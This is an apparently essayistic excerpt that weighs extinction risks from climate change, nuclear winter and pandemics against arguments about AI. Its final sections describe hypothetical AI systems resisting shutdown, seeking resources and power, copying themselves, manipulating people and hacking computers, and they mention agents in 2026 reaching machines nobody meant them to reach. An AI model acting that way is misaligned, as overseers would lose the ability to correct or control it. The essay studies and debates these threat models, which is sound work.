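Willis and colleagues collected estimates of how likely several of these changes are. The chance of warming enough to cause irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet is 0 to 75 per cent in a moderate warming scenario and 80 to 90 per cent in a hotter one. Experts' estimates of the chance that the Amazon rainforest will collapse by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent with moderate warming. This wide range mainly shows that the experts disagree, but it also means that few of them rule out a collapse.

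Losing all of Greenland's ice would have enormous effects, but they would not reach everyone. The sea would rise by about 7 metres, enough to flood many of the world's largest cities. This would probably take many centuries, and most land lies well above that height. People could move inland, at great cost and probably with a great deal of conflict. Tipping points matter more to extinction risk when they cause further warming. Dying forests and thawing frozen ground release greenhouse gases, so crossing one tipping point can bring the climate closer to the next.

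Ecosystems can also collapse unexpectedly. Between 2018 and 2021, the number of snow crabs in the eastern Bering Sea fell by more than 10 billion. Willis and colleagues explain that the crabs starved because marine heatwaves had increased the amount of food each one needed while unusually many were concentrated in a small area. The fishery closed, and the tax revenue of a largely Indigenous community that relied on taxing the catch fell from about $2.5 million to about $200,000 in two years.

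A much larger loss of species would damage farming, fishing and water supplies around the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a review by Kareiva and Carranza, who doubt that this would end civilisation without something as unlikely as a 90 per cent loss of biodiversity.

### A runaway greenhouse effect

A runaway greenhouse effect would kill everyone. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so warming leads to more warming. In a runaway, this continues until the oceans boil away, as may have happened on Venus.

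On Earth the process normally stops because a warmer planet radiates more heat. It could run away only if the Earth absorbed more energy from sunlight than an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate to space. That limit is roughly 280 watts per square metre, and the Earth absorbs about 240. Extra CO<sub>2</sub> traps heat but has only a limited effect on how much sunlight the planet absorbs. The Earth also had much more CO<sub>2</sub> at several times in the distant past, and its oceans survived. For these reasons, climate scientists generally think human emissions can't cause a runaway greenhouse effect.

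A smaller jump in temperature is harder to rule out. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2019 model by Schneider and colleagues in which low clouds break up when CO<sub>2</sub> reaches about 1,300 parts per million. These clouds reflect sunlight, and losing them adds 8°C of warming in the model. Schneider and colleagues stress that substantial uncertainties remain.

The total warming in that case can be estimated from climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO<sub>2</sub>. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so the total is roughly *S* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* ÷ 280), where *S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the concentration of CO<sub>2</sub> in parts per million and 280 is the pre-industrial level. With a sensitivity of 3°C, 1,300 parts per million gives about 6.6°C. The loss of the clouds would bring this to nearly 15°C.

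Warming of 15°C would make much of the tropics unliveable for at least part of the year, and no one can be confident how many people the rest of the planet could feed. Willis and colleagues found only a few studies of the economic effects of warming above 5°C. Extreme warming is the most serious physical route to extinction, but a remote one. The air now contains about 430 parts per million of CO<sub>2</sub>. At the recent increase of about 3 parts per million a year, it would take almost 300 years to reach 1,300. Emissions would have to stay high for centuries, unless someone, or an AI system, deliberately warmed the planet.

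### War and collapse

Warming could also lead people to kill each other, or destroy the institutions that keep them alive. Drought and disasters can push people to migrate and compete for water and land. Governments with less money and more emergencies may lose control, and a conflict over a river or a border may draw in larger powers. Willis and colleagues call this sort of chain of events a cascade and consider it one of four ways climate change could cause a global catastrophe.

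Most of the economic studies that Willis and colleagues review don't project a collapse. The usual estimate is that warming will cost 1 to 2 per cent of world output by 2100, though some recent studies put the loss at 10 to 20 per cent and a few at more than half. Willis and colleagues expect that without climate damage the world economy would be about 3.5 times as large in 2100 as it was in 2023, so it would still be larger than it is today even if warming halved it.

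But a world average doesn't show how large the losses could be in the countries where governments are most likely to fall. Some studies suggest that developing nations could lose as much as 64 per cent of their output with 2 to 3°C of warming. Economists also have little basis for predicting how a failed government would affect its neighbours. Willis and colleagues say that the thresholds at which societies break down are largely unknown and probably depend only partly on the climate.

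Even if many governments fell, large numbers of people would survive. Humans lived without modern states for most of history, and the failure of one state doesn't stop farmers in another from growing food. War is more dangerous, especially with nuclear or biological weapons. The weapons, or the famine that followed their use, would cause most of the deaths in such a war. Whether it killed everyone would depend far more on the weapons and their effects than on the temperature.

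### The Climate Endgame debate

None of these routes clearly leads to extinction, but that could partly be because few researchers have looked. Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues argued this in 2022 in *Climate Endgame*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, calling the worst outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored". The outcomes they had in mind range from the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population to eventual human extinction, according to ScienceBlog's *Climate change potential to end humanity dangerously underexplored*.

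Kemp and colleagues proposed research on how warming could cause mass extinctions and kill very large numbers of people, and on how vulnerable societies are to cascades. They wanted scientists to combine the results with what is known about other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment", and they asked the IPCC to devote a report to the subject. Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024) made a similar appeal two years later.

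The IPCC's reports don't settle the question. Willis and colleagues point out that its special report on 1.5°C of warming doesn't identify climate change as an existential risk to humanity. They add that its latest full assessment uses such terms only for particular places, species or populations, such as small island states. The IPCC could have found no good evidence of a threat to everyone, but it could also have had few studies of extreme warming to assess, which is Kemp's complaint.

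Kemp also points out that climate change has played a role in every mass extinction. This is a good reason to take severe warming seriously, but it is weak evidence about human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that lava eruptions that can last hundreds of thousands of years probably played a significant part in three of the five largest mass extinctions. Many of the species that died out also lived in a narrow range of conditions, whereas people live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic.

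Pielke reads the RAND assessment as largely rejecting the most extreme claims in the literature and clearly concluding that climate change is not a catastrophic health risk, even over a century. The available projections of deaths support that conclusion, at least under the assessment's high threshold of about 2 billion deaths. Willis and colleagues cite a projection of 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050, with an upper limit of 736,000. At the higher rate, reaching 2 billion deaths would take about 2,700 years.

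Those projections include deaths from causes that researchers know how to model, such as hunger and disease, but not deaths from a nuclear war caused by warming. Pielke also emphasises the finding that most climate risks are local or regional, but Willis and colleagues add that many regional disasters together could amount to a global catastrophe. They say the warming now projected has a low but not zero chance of threatening civilisation or human existence, which is more cautious than Pielke's summary.

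It also isn't clear whether new research is making the danger look better or worse, because scientists now expect less warming than they once feared but more damage from each degree. Kemp (2023) argues that many ecological threats look worse the more scientists learn about them. Willis and colleagues partly agree, since estimates of the chance of crossing dangerous thresholds have generally risen. But the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes as a sign that the most catastrophic scenarios have become less likely, and UNEP's projection of warming under current policies has fallen since 2024.

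Kemp and colleagues make a strong case for more research. The lack of studies is a reason not to treat a low estimate of extinction risk as precise, but it doesn't establish that extinction is likely, because it is compatible with either a high risk or a very low one.

### Climate change as a risk factor

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Ord still takes climate change seriously as a risk factor. Warming could, for instance, worsen relations between nuclear powers, expose people to unfamiliar diseases as frozen ground thaws, or leave governments with less money and attention for other dangers.

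Climate change could add more to extinction risk by making other hazards worse than by causing extinction directly. Suppose other hazards together have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, and warming is responsible for a tenth of that chance. Its indirect contribution would be half a percentage point, five times as large as a direct risk of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why a very low direct risk isn't enough to dismiss climate change.

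Some researchers think that calling climate change a risk factor still understates the problem. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, treat it as a contributor to both catastrophic and existential risk, and draw on research into one cascade that starts with warming. The "risk factor" label works best when warming worsens a separate hazard, such as a war that might have happened anyway. It works less well if warming ruins harvests, the food shortage brings down governments, and their fall leads to a wider famine. That chain involves no separate hazard, so it seems artificial to say that climate change only contributed to the deaths.

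Warming could also make another disaster permanent. CO<sub>2</sub> can stay in the air for thousands of years. If a war or pandemic killed most people and stopped most emissions, the temperature would soon level off, according to Willis and colleagues, but would not quickly fall. The survivors would have to rebuild farming in a hotter climate while the seas continued to rise. This might slow their recovery or, in the worst case, prevent it, making an otherwise survivable catastrophe existential.

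The evidence about climate change is strongest for the early steps between emissions and deaths. Willis and colleagues rate measurements of the atmosphere, oceans and land as high-quality and temperature projections up to 2050 as robust. They find significant uncertainty about tipping points, and high uncertainty about how damage spreads through food supplies, migration and conflict. Extinction would depend mostly on those later steps. Scientists can be sure that greenhouse gases are warming the planet and that people are already dying as a result, but the chance that warming will kill everyone appears low and is hard to estimate.

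## Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

People developed nuclear and biological weapons to be able to kill with them, whereas climate change is a side effect of burning fuel for energy. The 2023 statement on extinction risk listed AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The comparison has some basis, because people create all three hazards, or could make them worse, and nobody has a long enough record to estimate how often they will cause a catastrophe.

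### Risks that depend on decisions

Unlike an asteroid's path, the chance of nuclear war depends on what a few leaders believe, fear and order, so it can change within days. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century that run from negligible to more than 80 per cent. That range is too wide to be much help in estimating the true figure, and the estimates are for war, which is much more likely than extinction.

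History doesn't narrow the range of estimates much. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in August 1945, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. That record is too short to tell whether deterrence works well or the world has been lucky several times.

A scientific finding can change the risk of nuclear war. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes "self-assured destruction", the idea that the climate effects of a successful first strike would ruin the attacker. Leaders who believed this would have another reason not to strike.

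Governments can also reduce the danger by disarming. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total has levelled out over the past 15 years, and that about 9,615 warheads were deployable in June 2025.

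### Deaths from explosions and from famine

A nuclear explosion kills through heat, blast and radiation, mostly in and around the target. Burning cities would also produce soot. If enough of it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. The resulting cold and darkness, called a nuclear winter, could cause famine even in countries that took no part in the war. A nuclear winter resembles the winter after a large asteroid impact.

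The main study of the famine is by Xia and colleagues (2022), whose death tolls ÓhÉigeartaigh cites in his review. They modelled five wars between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies. For each war, they put an assumed amount of soot into a climate model. They then used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to model maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes in the sea to model fisheries. From these results they estimated the effect on other crops and livestock, and added up the calories left in each country.

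Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food. In the results below, people also eat half of the crops normally fed to animals. Each country gives as many people as it can enough food to survive, and the rest get nothing.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
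|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Of the three wars with 250 weapons, each successive one uses more powerful weapons. In every war, famine threatens between 9 and 18 times as many people as the weapons kill directly. In the largest war, the temperature over farmland falls by almost 15°C, and the calories from the main crops fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

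Many of these deaths would depend on what people did after the war. Xia and colleagues calculate that the world could still feed everyone in the 47-million-tonne case if countries shared food equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now grown for animals. No such measures would be enough in the largest war. The study leaves out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods that grow with little light, which could save lives. It also leaves out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

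### Doubts about the soot

Xia and colleagues assume that the soot has already reached the stratosphere, so their death tolls are only as reliable as that assumption. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two research groups that reached opposite conclusions about nuclear winter, and traces the disagreement to how each group treated the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

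One of the groups works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the climate's response for a war between India and Pakistan. Most of the simulated soot never rose above weather systems. Temperature changes were small, brief and mostly near the Arctic.

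Urban density may explain part of the difference. The news site ZME Science describes another study of a regional war, in which fires in dense urban areas cooled the planet by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires had little or no effect. Dense areas hold more fuel in a small space, so their fires burn hotter and can lift smoke higher.

Wildfires provide some evidence for one step in the nuclear winter argument. Large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, and it lasted for many months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot that high, and even the smallest war in the table would need to put up 250 times as much.

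*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is a review by the US National Academies, requested by Congress. It includes no new modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout. It identifies the fires and the human response as the most uncertain parts of the problem. Researchers don't know how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much rising soot the rain would remove. They can simulate the climate's response to a given amount of soot with more confidence.

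The committee also thought that a country would probably use about half its arsenal. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in Xia's largest war. Fewer warheads would probably produce less soot, but not necessarily in proportion. In Xia's scenarios, 500 weapons produce almost a third as much soot as 4,400 do.

Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to dispute it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their scientists' judgement, and he doesn't regard the civilian scientists as politically neutral either. These interests are a good reason to want independent checks, but they aren't evidence about how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

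Reisner's result seriously challenges the estimates for a regional war. But it doesn't directly test a war between the United States and Russia, which would burn far more cities, so a famine that kills billions remains possible.

### Why a nuclear war would probably leave survivors

If Xia's largest estimate is right, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010 would still have food after two years. Even if all 360 million direct deaths came from that group, roughly a billion people would remain. Such a war would kill about 80 to 85 per cent of humanity in its first two years, compared with 99 per cent in the war Parfit imagined.

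More people would die after that, since harvests would be worst in the third and fourth years. But a tenth of normal crop production could feed hundreds of millions of people if it grew where they lived. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could keep producing enough food even in the largest war, mainly because its wheat held up, and that New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. The Australian result is uncertain because the model simulates only spring wheat. Both countries could also receive large numbers of refugees.

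Radiation and damage to the ozone layer would add to the deaths. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports a simulation in which even a small war spread radioactive fallout across much of the world. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light once the sky clears. Xu and colleagues cite a simulation of the 150-million-tonne case in which the ultraviolet index passed 35 in the tropics between the sixth and tenth years. The World Health Organization classifies anything above 11 as extreme.

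Skin cancer would still kill far fewer people than hunger. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after a regional war. After the larger war, they estimate slightly fewer than normal, because soot would block sunlight for years before the ozone loss exposed people to more ultraviolet light. The damage to crops and animals could matter more, but no one has yet quantified it.

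These results fit the view of most authors. Vold and Harris cite three works, from 1982 to 2012, whose authors consider extinction from nuclear war relatively unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Willis and colleagues, however, write that severe ecological damage "could result in human extinction". Present evidence doesn't rule this out, because scientists have studied sudden cooling much less than warming. But to cause extinction, the damage would have to kill every surviving group, including those far from the war with food and farmland.

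### Why natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone

A pandemic leaves farms and cities standing, and it can reach countries thousands of kilometres apart within days. To cause extinction, it would have to infect almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to do this by itself.

Several things make it hard for a pandemic to kill everyone. A disease needs new people to infect, and fewer remain as people die, recover with immunity or stay away from others. People also vary in their resistance, and some live on remote islands or in isolated settlements. Even if a disease infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.9 per cent of them, 8 million would survive, many of them probably immune.

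The historical record supports this. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people. The epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but the survivors have millions of descendants.

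These cases show that disease can destroy whole societies without destroying the species. Modern conditions could change the odds somewhat. Air travel spreads infections quickly, and cities depend on workers to supply food, water and power. But earlier societies had no vaccines and didn't know what caused their epidemics.

### Why engineered disease worries researchers more

Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and a disease that killed all its hosts would die out with them. A person designing a disease could give it properties that natural selection would not favour. Small groups may also become able to do this as scientific progress continues to reduce the cost, equipment and expertise required.

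Some people have wanted to kill on this scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a biological weapon and killed people in attacks with nerve agent. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members. States have run much larger biological weapons programmes, although the Biological Weapons Convention now bans them. A government would normally have little reason to release a disease that could kill its own people, so the worst cases would more likely involve an accident, a miscalculation or a group like Aum.

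An engineered disease could also do harm by attacking crops, or by making so many people ill or afraid that food and power supplies failed. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms unlike any existing life. They warned that these bacteria might infect people, animals and plants. That would remove one of the main limits on the harm a pandemic can do, which is that survivors usually still have food.

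No one has good evidence about how likely these outcomes are. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics to be as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie called extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for assessing the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Those who are more concerned about engineered disease base their concern on what future technology may allow, and they still have to explain how the disease would reach the last isolated groups. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is most plausible if one or more diseases combine with other disasters.

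### Weapons and viruses in storage

To judge the danger of a nuclear missile or a virus, one has to know what could release it and what would happen next. A missile in its silo and a virus in a sealed freezer harm nobody, so someone who knew them only in that state would have no reason to fear them.

An object's size is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The largest nuclear war Xia modeled involves 4,400 warheads, each of which explodes only once, whereas a tiny amount of a virus could start a pandemic because it copies itself in each person it infects.

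Most things in storage are harmless and stay harmless when someone takes them out. The comparison with missiles and viruses shows that sitting quietly in a building doesn't make something safe, but it gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous.

The reason to take extinction risk from nuclear weapons and disease seriously comes from experience. A single bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima, and disease has killed people throughout history. Even nuclear winter has partial precedents, since the volcanic eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815 cooled the climate and led to famine. The step from mass death to extinction is still an extrapolation, but it starts from mechanisms that have already killed millions of people.

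ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three proposed routes from AI to a global catastrophe. In two of them, AI makes war more destructive or speeds up dangerous science such as bioengineering, so the deaths could come from weapons or diseases whose effects people already know. In the third, humans lose control of a highly capable AI system that pursues its goals without regard for their survival. No one has observed a loss of control that killed people on a large scale, as the bombing of Hiroshima did, so anyone who thinks it could end in extinction has to argue for how that would happen.

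## The argument that software in a warehouse is no obvious threat to humanity

Critics who doubt that anyone can make that case often start with what an AI system physically is. An asteroid strikes the planet and greenhouse gases heat it, but an AI system sits on computers in a building that looks like a warehouse. A book review in The Spectator draws a similar contrast, calling asteroid strikes and other familiar hazards "much more dangerous in the real world". Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

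1. A large asteroid impact or a much hotter climate would physically affect people everywhere.
2. An AI system is software running on computers in a building.
3. Software affects anything outside the building only through what people connect to it.
4. Therefore, AI does not obviously threaten human extinction.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems, unlike asteroids, are software. People disagree about what will be connected to these systems, and about how reassuring it is that software in a warehouse poses no obvious threat.

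### What is in the building

An AI data centre contains long rows of servers, where specialised chips do most of the work by carrying out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The AI system itself is mainly its model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. When someone sends a request, the chips combine it with the weights to calculate an output, which may be text for a person or a command for another program.

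The rest of the building keeps the chips running. Transformers and cables bring in electricity, batteries cover short interruptions, and pumps and fans carry away the heat. Technicians replace parts that fail. The chips stop within minutes without power and cooling, and the weights can't do anything unless chips are running them.

Even the largest of these buildings uses little energy compared with what natural disasters release. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first, at about 946 megawatts. Running at that power for a year, a data centre would use about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, equivalent to roughly 7 megatons of TNT. The Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in about a quarter of a second. A 50-metre asteroid, which could destroy a city, would release more in seconds. A 10-kilometre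 asteroid would hit with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, which Colossus 2 would take about 10 million years to use.

Carbon emissions add little to the danger. If gas turbines generated all that electricity, at about 0.4 kilograms of CO<sub>2</sub> per kilowatt-hour, they would emit some 3.3 million tonnes a year, or about 0.01 per cent of the world's CO<sub>2</sub> emissions. A thousand such data centres would contribute seriously to climate change, but that is a hazard people already know about and can measure.

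An AI catastrophe would therefore have to come from the system directing other things, such as weapons, laboratories, factories or people. The energy comparison does not limit how much harm the system could do this way. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but the leader of a nuclear state can start a war.

### Switches, bodies and supply chains

The simplest reason for confidence is that people can turn computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2016 he responded to an extinction scenario by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then switch the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt regarded AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

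An off switch works if people notice the danger in time, know which computers to turn off, and control all of them. The Continuations blog post *Thinking About AI* objects that by the time anyone recognised a superintelligent system, it would have spread to many computers and might have tricked people into building defences for it. This assumes the system can already copy itself and hide. A large model also needs a lot of expensive hardware, so a copy on an ordinary laptop would be close to useless. The more realistic problem is a copy in someone else's data centre, whose owner doesn't know what it is or doesn't want to turn it off. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI, switching it off would also do serious harm, so officials would want to be very sure before they did it.

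AI also has no body. In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues identify three ways one species can drive another to extinction. It can compete with the other species for resources, hunt or over-consume it, or change its climate or environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its resources, it can't hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is up to us.

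One of their own examples makes this less reassuring. They write that plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species. They use the example to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, but it also shows that something can cause a mass extinction without intending harm or even being aware of its victims. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says people would tend to die "as a side effect" if a powerful AI that didn't care about them used the world's resources for its own ends. However, the plants could alter the atmosphere, and no AI system can yet do anything comparable.

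Richards and colleagues accept that an AI with control over weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people. They think a flawed and fairly stupid system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one, and point to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs when certain conditions are met. The danger from software can depend much more on what it controls than on how clever it is.

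Their best argument is that, to do without people, an AI system would need automated supply chains, including mines, ships, power plants, chip factories, construction crews and cable layers. An article in Understanding AI noted that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. If an AI killed everyone today, the electricity grid would soon fail and the AI would stop running. Richards and colleagues conclude that a superintelligent system would probably try to preserve humanity, because it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

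An AI's dependence on human workers is a strong reason to doubt that it would deliberately cause extinction in the near future. It is a weaker reason to doubt other outcomes. A system that needed workers could keep them under its control, which would be disempowerment rather than extinction. It might also mistakenly destroy something it depended on, as people have done with many fisheries. And a terrorist who used AI to make a weapon wouldn't care whether the data centres survived.

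AI's dependence on people could also end. Richards and colleagues expect robotics to progress more slowly than AI, because machines have to be built while software can be copied almost instantly. One reader of the Understanding AI article expected suitable robots soon and suggested banning them so that computers would still depend on people. Some of the wider disagreement also seems to be about timing. GZERO Media reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who takes extinction risk seriously, thinks that he and the sceptic Yann LeCun disagree about the timeframe and that people exaggerate how divided scientists are.

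Another objection is that an AI would have no reason to want to dominate anyone. Vold and Harris report that LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, accuse those who fear AI of wrongly attributing human traits to machines. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argues that a computer could "want" something only if it had emotions. But a chess program reliably protects its king without any feelings, and in that sense a system can pursue a goal without wanting anything. Vold and Harris quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

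Shermer also thinks there will be plenty of time to build in safeguards, partly because predictions of the apocalypse have always been wrong. That record is poor evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, though it is good evidence against predictions of lesser disasters.

### Chances to intervene

Each of these objections assumes that people will have a chance to step in before an AI can cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. People decide whether to build a superintelligent system, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, and whether to let AI near weapons of mass destruction. If these checkpoints fail, people can try to shut the system down. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", prefers to step in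 at the first checkpoint.

Swoboda and colleagues think the chances of preventing a disaster are much less promising once someone has built a superintelligence. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on financial markets, impersonate people with fake video, or persuade someone to give it access. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, so it has little bearing on systems that are only as capable as people. Those might well fail at one of these steps, and people could then respond.

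People do have earlier opportunities to prevent harm, but they may not take them. Governments have known for decades how to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The same problem applies to a forum post by Barak Gila, a former software engineer, which argues that AI, like climate change, is a danger that is "real, but not existential". Gila accepts that AI agents won't reliably share human goals, but he expects people to keep them away from nuclear codes, restrict dangerous models, and bomb any organisation that an AI takes over and turns to crime. He also expects industry and the military to use these agents heavily. The more useful the agents are, the harder it will be to keep them disconnected.

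Some critics respond that the danger then lies in human weakness, and that careful design, use and regulation would be enough to deal with it. Swoboda and colleagues see a problem with either meaning of "human weakness". If it means particular failings such as greed or carelessness, some disasters might not involve it, because research teams that each acted responsibly could still produce something dangerous together. If it means any human decision that contributes to a disaster, then every technological risk comes from human weakness, and saying so doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI.

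### How an AI might escape control

Vold and Harris set out an older argument that AI could pose an existential risk even if nobody acts maliciously. It starts from the claim that someone could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and that people might be unable to control it. Humans decide what happens to gorillas largely because humans are more intelligent, and a more capable AI might similarly decide what happens to humans.

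Two theses from Bostrom connect this loss of control to harm. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent, so a very capable system might have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals will probably pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves, because these help with nearly any goal. Some of these sub-goals conflict with human interests. Vold and Harris conclude from these premises that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

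The examples in this literature are often strange. In one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and the chemical reaction it devises uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Russell has everyone slowly suffocate, but losing that much oxygen would be roughly like moving from sea level to an altitude of 2,400 metres, and millions of people live higher than that in Bogotá. Vold and Harris suggest treating such stories as toy examples of a broader concern. That is fair, but a toy example can't show that a real case would kill everyone.

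They judge the risk to be very low. They think it depends on what would motivate an advanced AI and how much the AI could directly change the world. They also think the argument supports only an indirect risk, since in the usual scenarios people die because a system has taken or ruined something those people need.

Their "very low" is a judgement rather than a result. They say that they don't aim to assign probabilities, and an argument about what is *possible* can't be used to work out whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. In 2021 they described AI systems as limited to particular kinds of task, and cited Russell's view that people had been safe partly because most systems worked only in virtual worlds or laboratories. AI agents now write and run programs and use the internet, and in 2026 some got into computers that nobody had meant them to reach. What an AI can change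 in the world is now a more pressing question, although the ability to break into a computer falls far short of the ability to kill everyone.

Vold and Harris's classification of AI as an indirect risk is also questionable. They discuss a scenario from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues in which a powerful AI kills everyone to stop them from interfering with its plans, but doubt it because a deliberate decision to kill seems to require something like consciousness. Yet they say elsewhere that the argument about losing control doesn't depend on the machine being conscious, and the same seems true here. A program that compares plans by how likely they are to succeed could choose one that kills people without being aware of anything.

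The premise that software acts only through what people connect to it is too strong, because beliefs about software can also be dangerous. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side believes that some of its submarines would survive a surprise attack. Vold and Harris describe the worry that AI could find those submarines by analysing data from sensors and underwater drones. A government that believed its rival had such a system might strike first in a crisis, even if the system did not exist. The deaths would come from a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors.

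### The power-seeking argument

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give a fuller reply to the idea that software stays where people put it. They ask why an AI system might seek power, how it might succeed, why this could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such a system. "Seeking power" here means behaviour such as acquiring resources or resisting being switched off, and doesn't imply that the system has any feelings about power.

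They answer the first question with instrumental convergence. An AI whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent more computers. It would also prove more theorems if nobody turned it off. Money and staying switched on would help with many other goals too, so a system might seek both without anyone intending it.

Critics have challenged the argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to adopt sub-goals such as improving itself and seeking power. Gallow examined each proposed sub-goal and found good support for only some of them. Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself, because it couldn't be sure that its improved successor would share its goals. Drexler thinks people can build very capable AI that has no goals of its own in the relevant sense. The most important objection may be Goertzel's, that designers' intentions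 and training will shape future systems' goals, so they won't be drawn at random from all imaginable goals. Even if most possible goals favour seeking power, the goals of actual systems might not.

Bales and colleagues accept that this is a gap and want both sides to say more about the goals AI systems are likely to have. Still, companies have a reason to build in goals, because goals make a system better at long and complicated tasks. Training might also produce goals that nobody planned.

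Another group of critics expects highly intelligent systems to have good goals. Müller and Cannon argue that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on what it was doing and revise an absurd or cruel goal. Bales and colleagues reply that some intelligent people in history threatened whole populations and never revised their goals. These examples show that general intelligence and dangerous aims can go together, though they don't prove that AI would be the same.

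#### Ways of gaining power

The best-known way that software in a warehouse could gain power is by being extremely capable. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists what Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system might do: hack software around the world, manipulate people, quickly make a fortune, and conduct research that led to even better AI. In each case, the system would send information out of the warehouse, and people or machines elsewhere would act on it.

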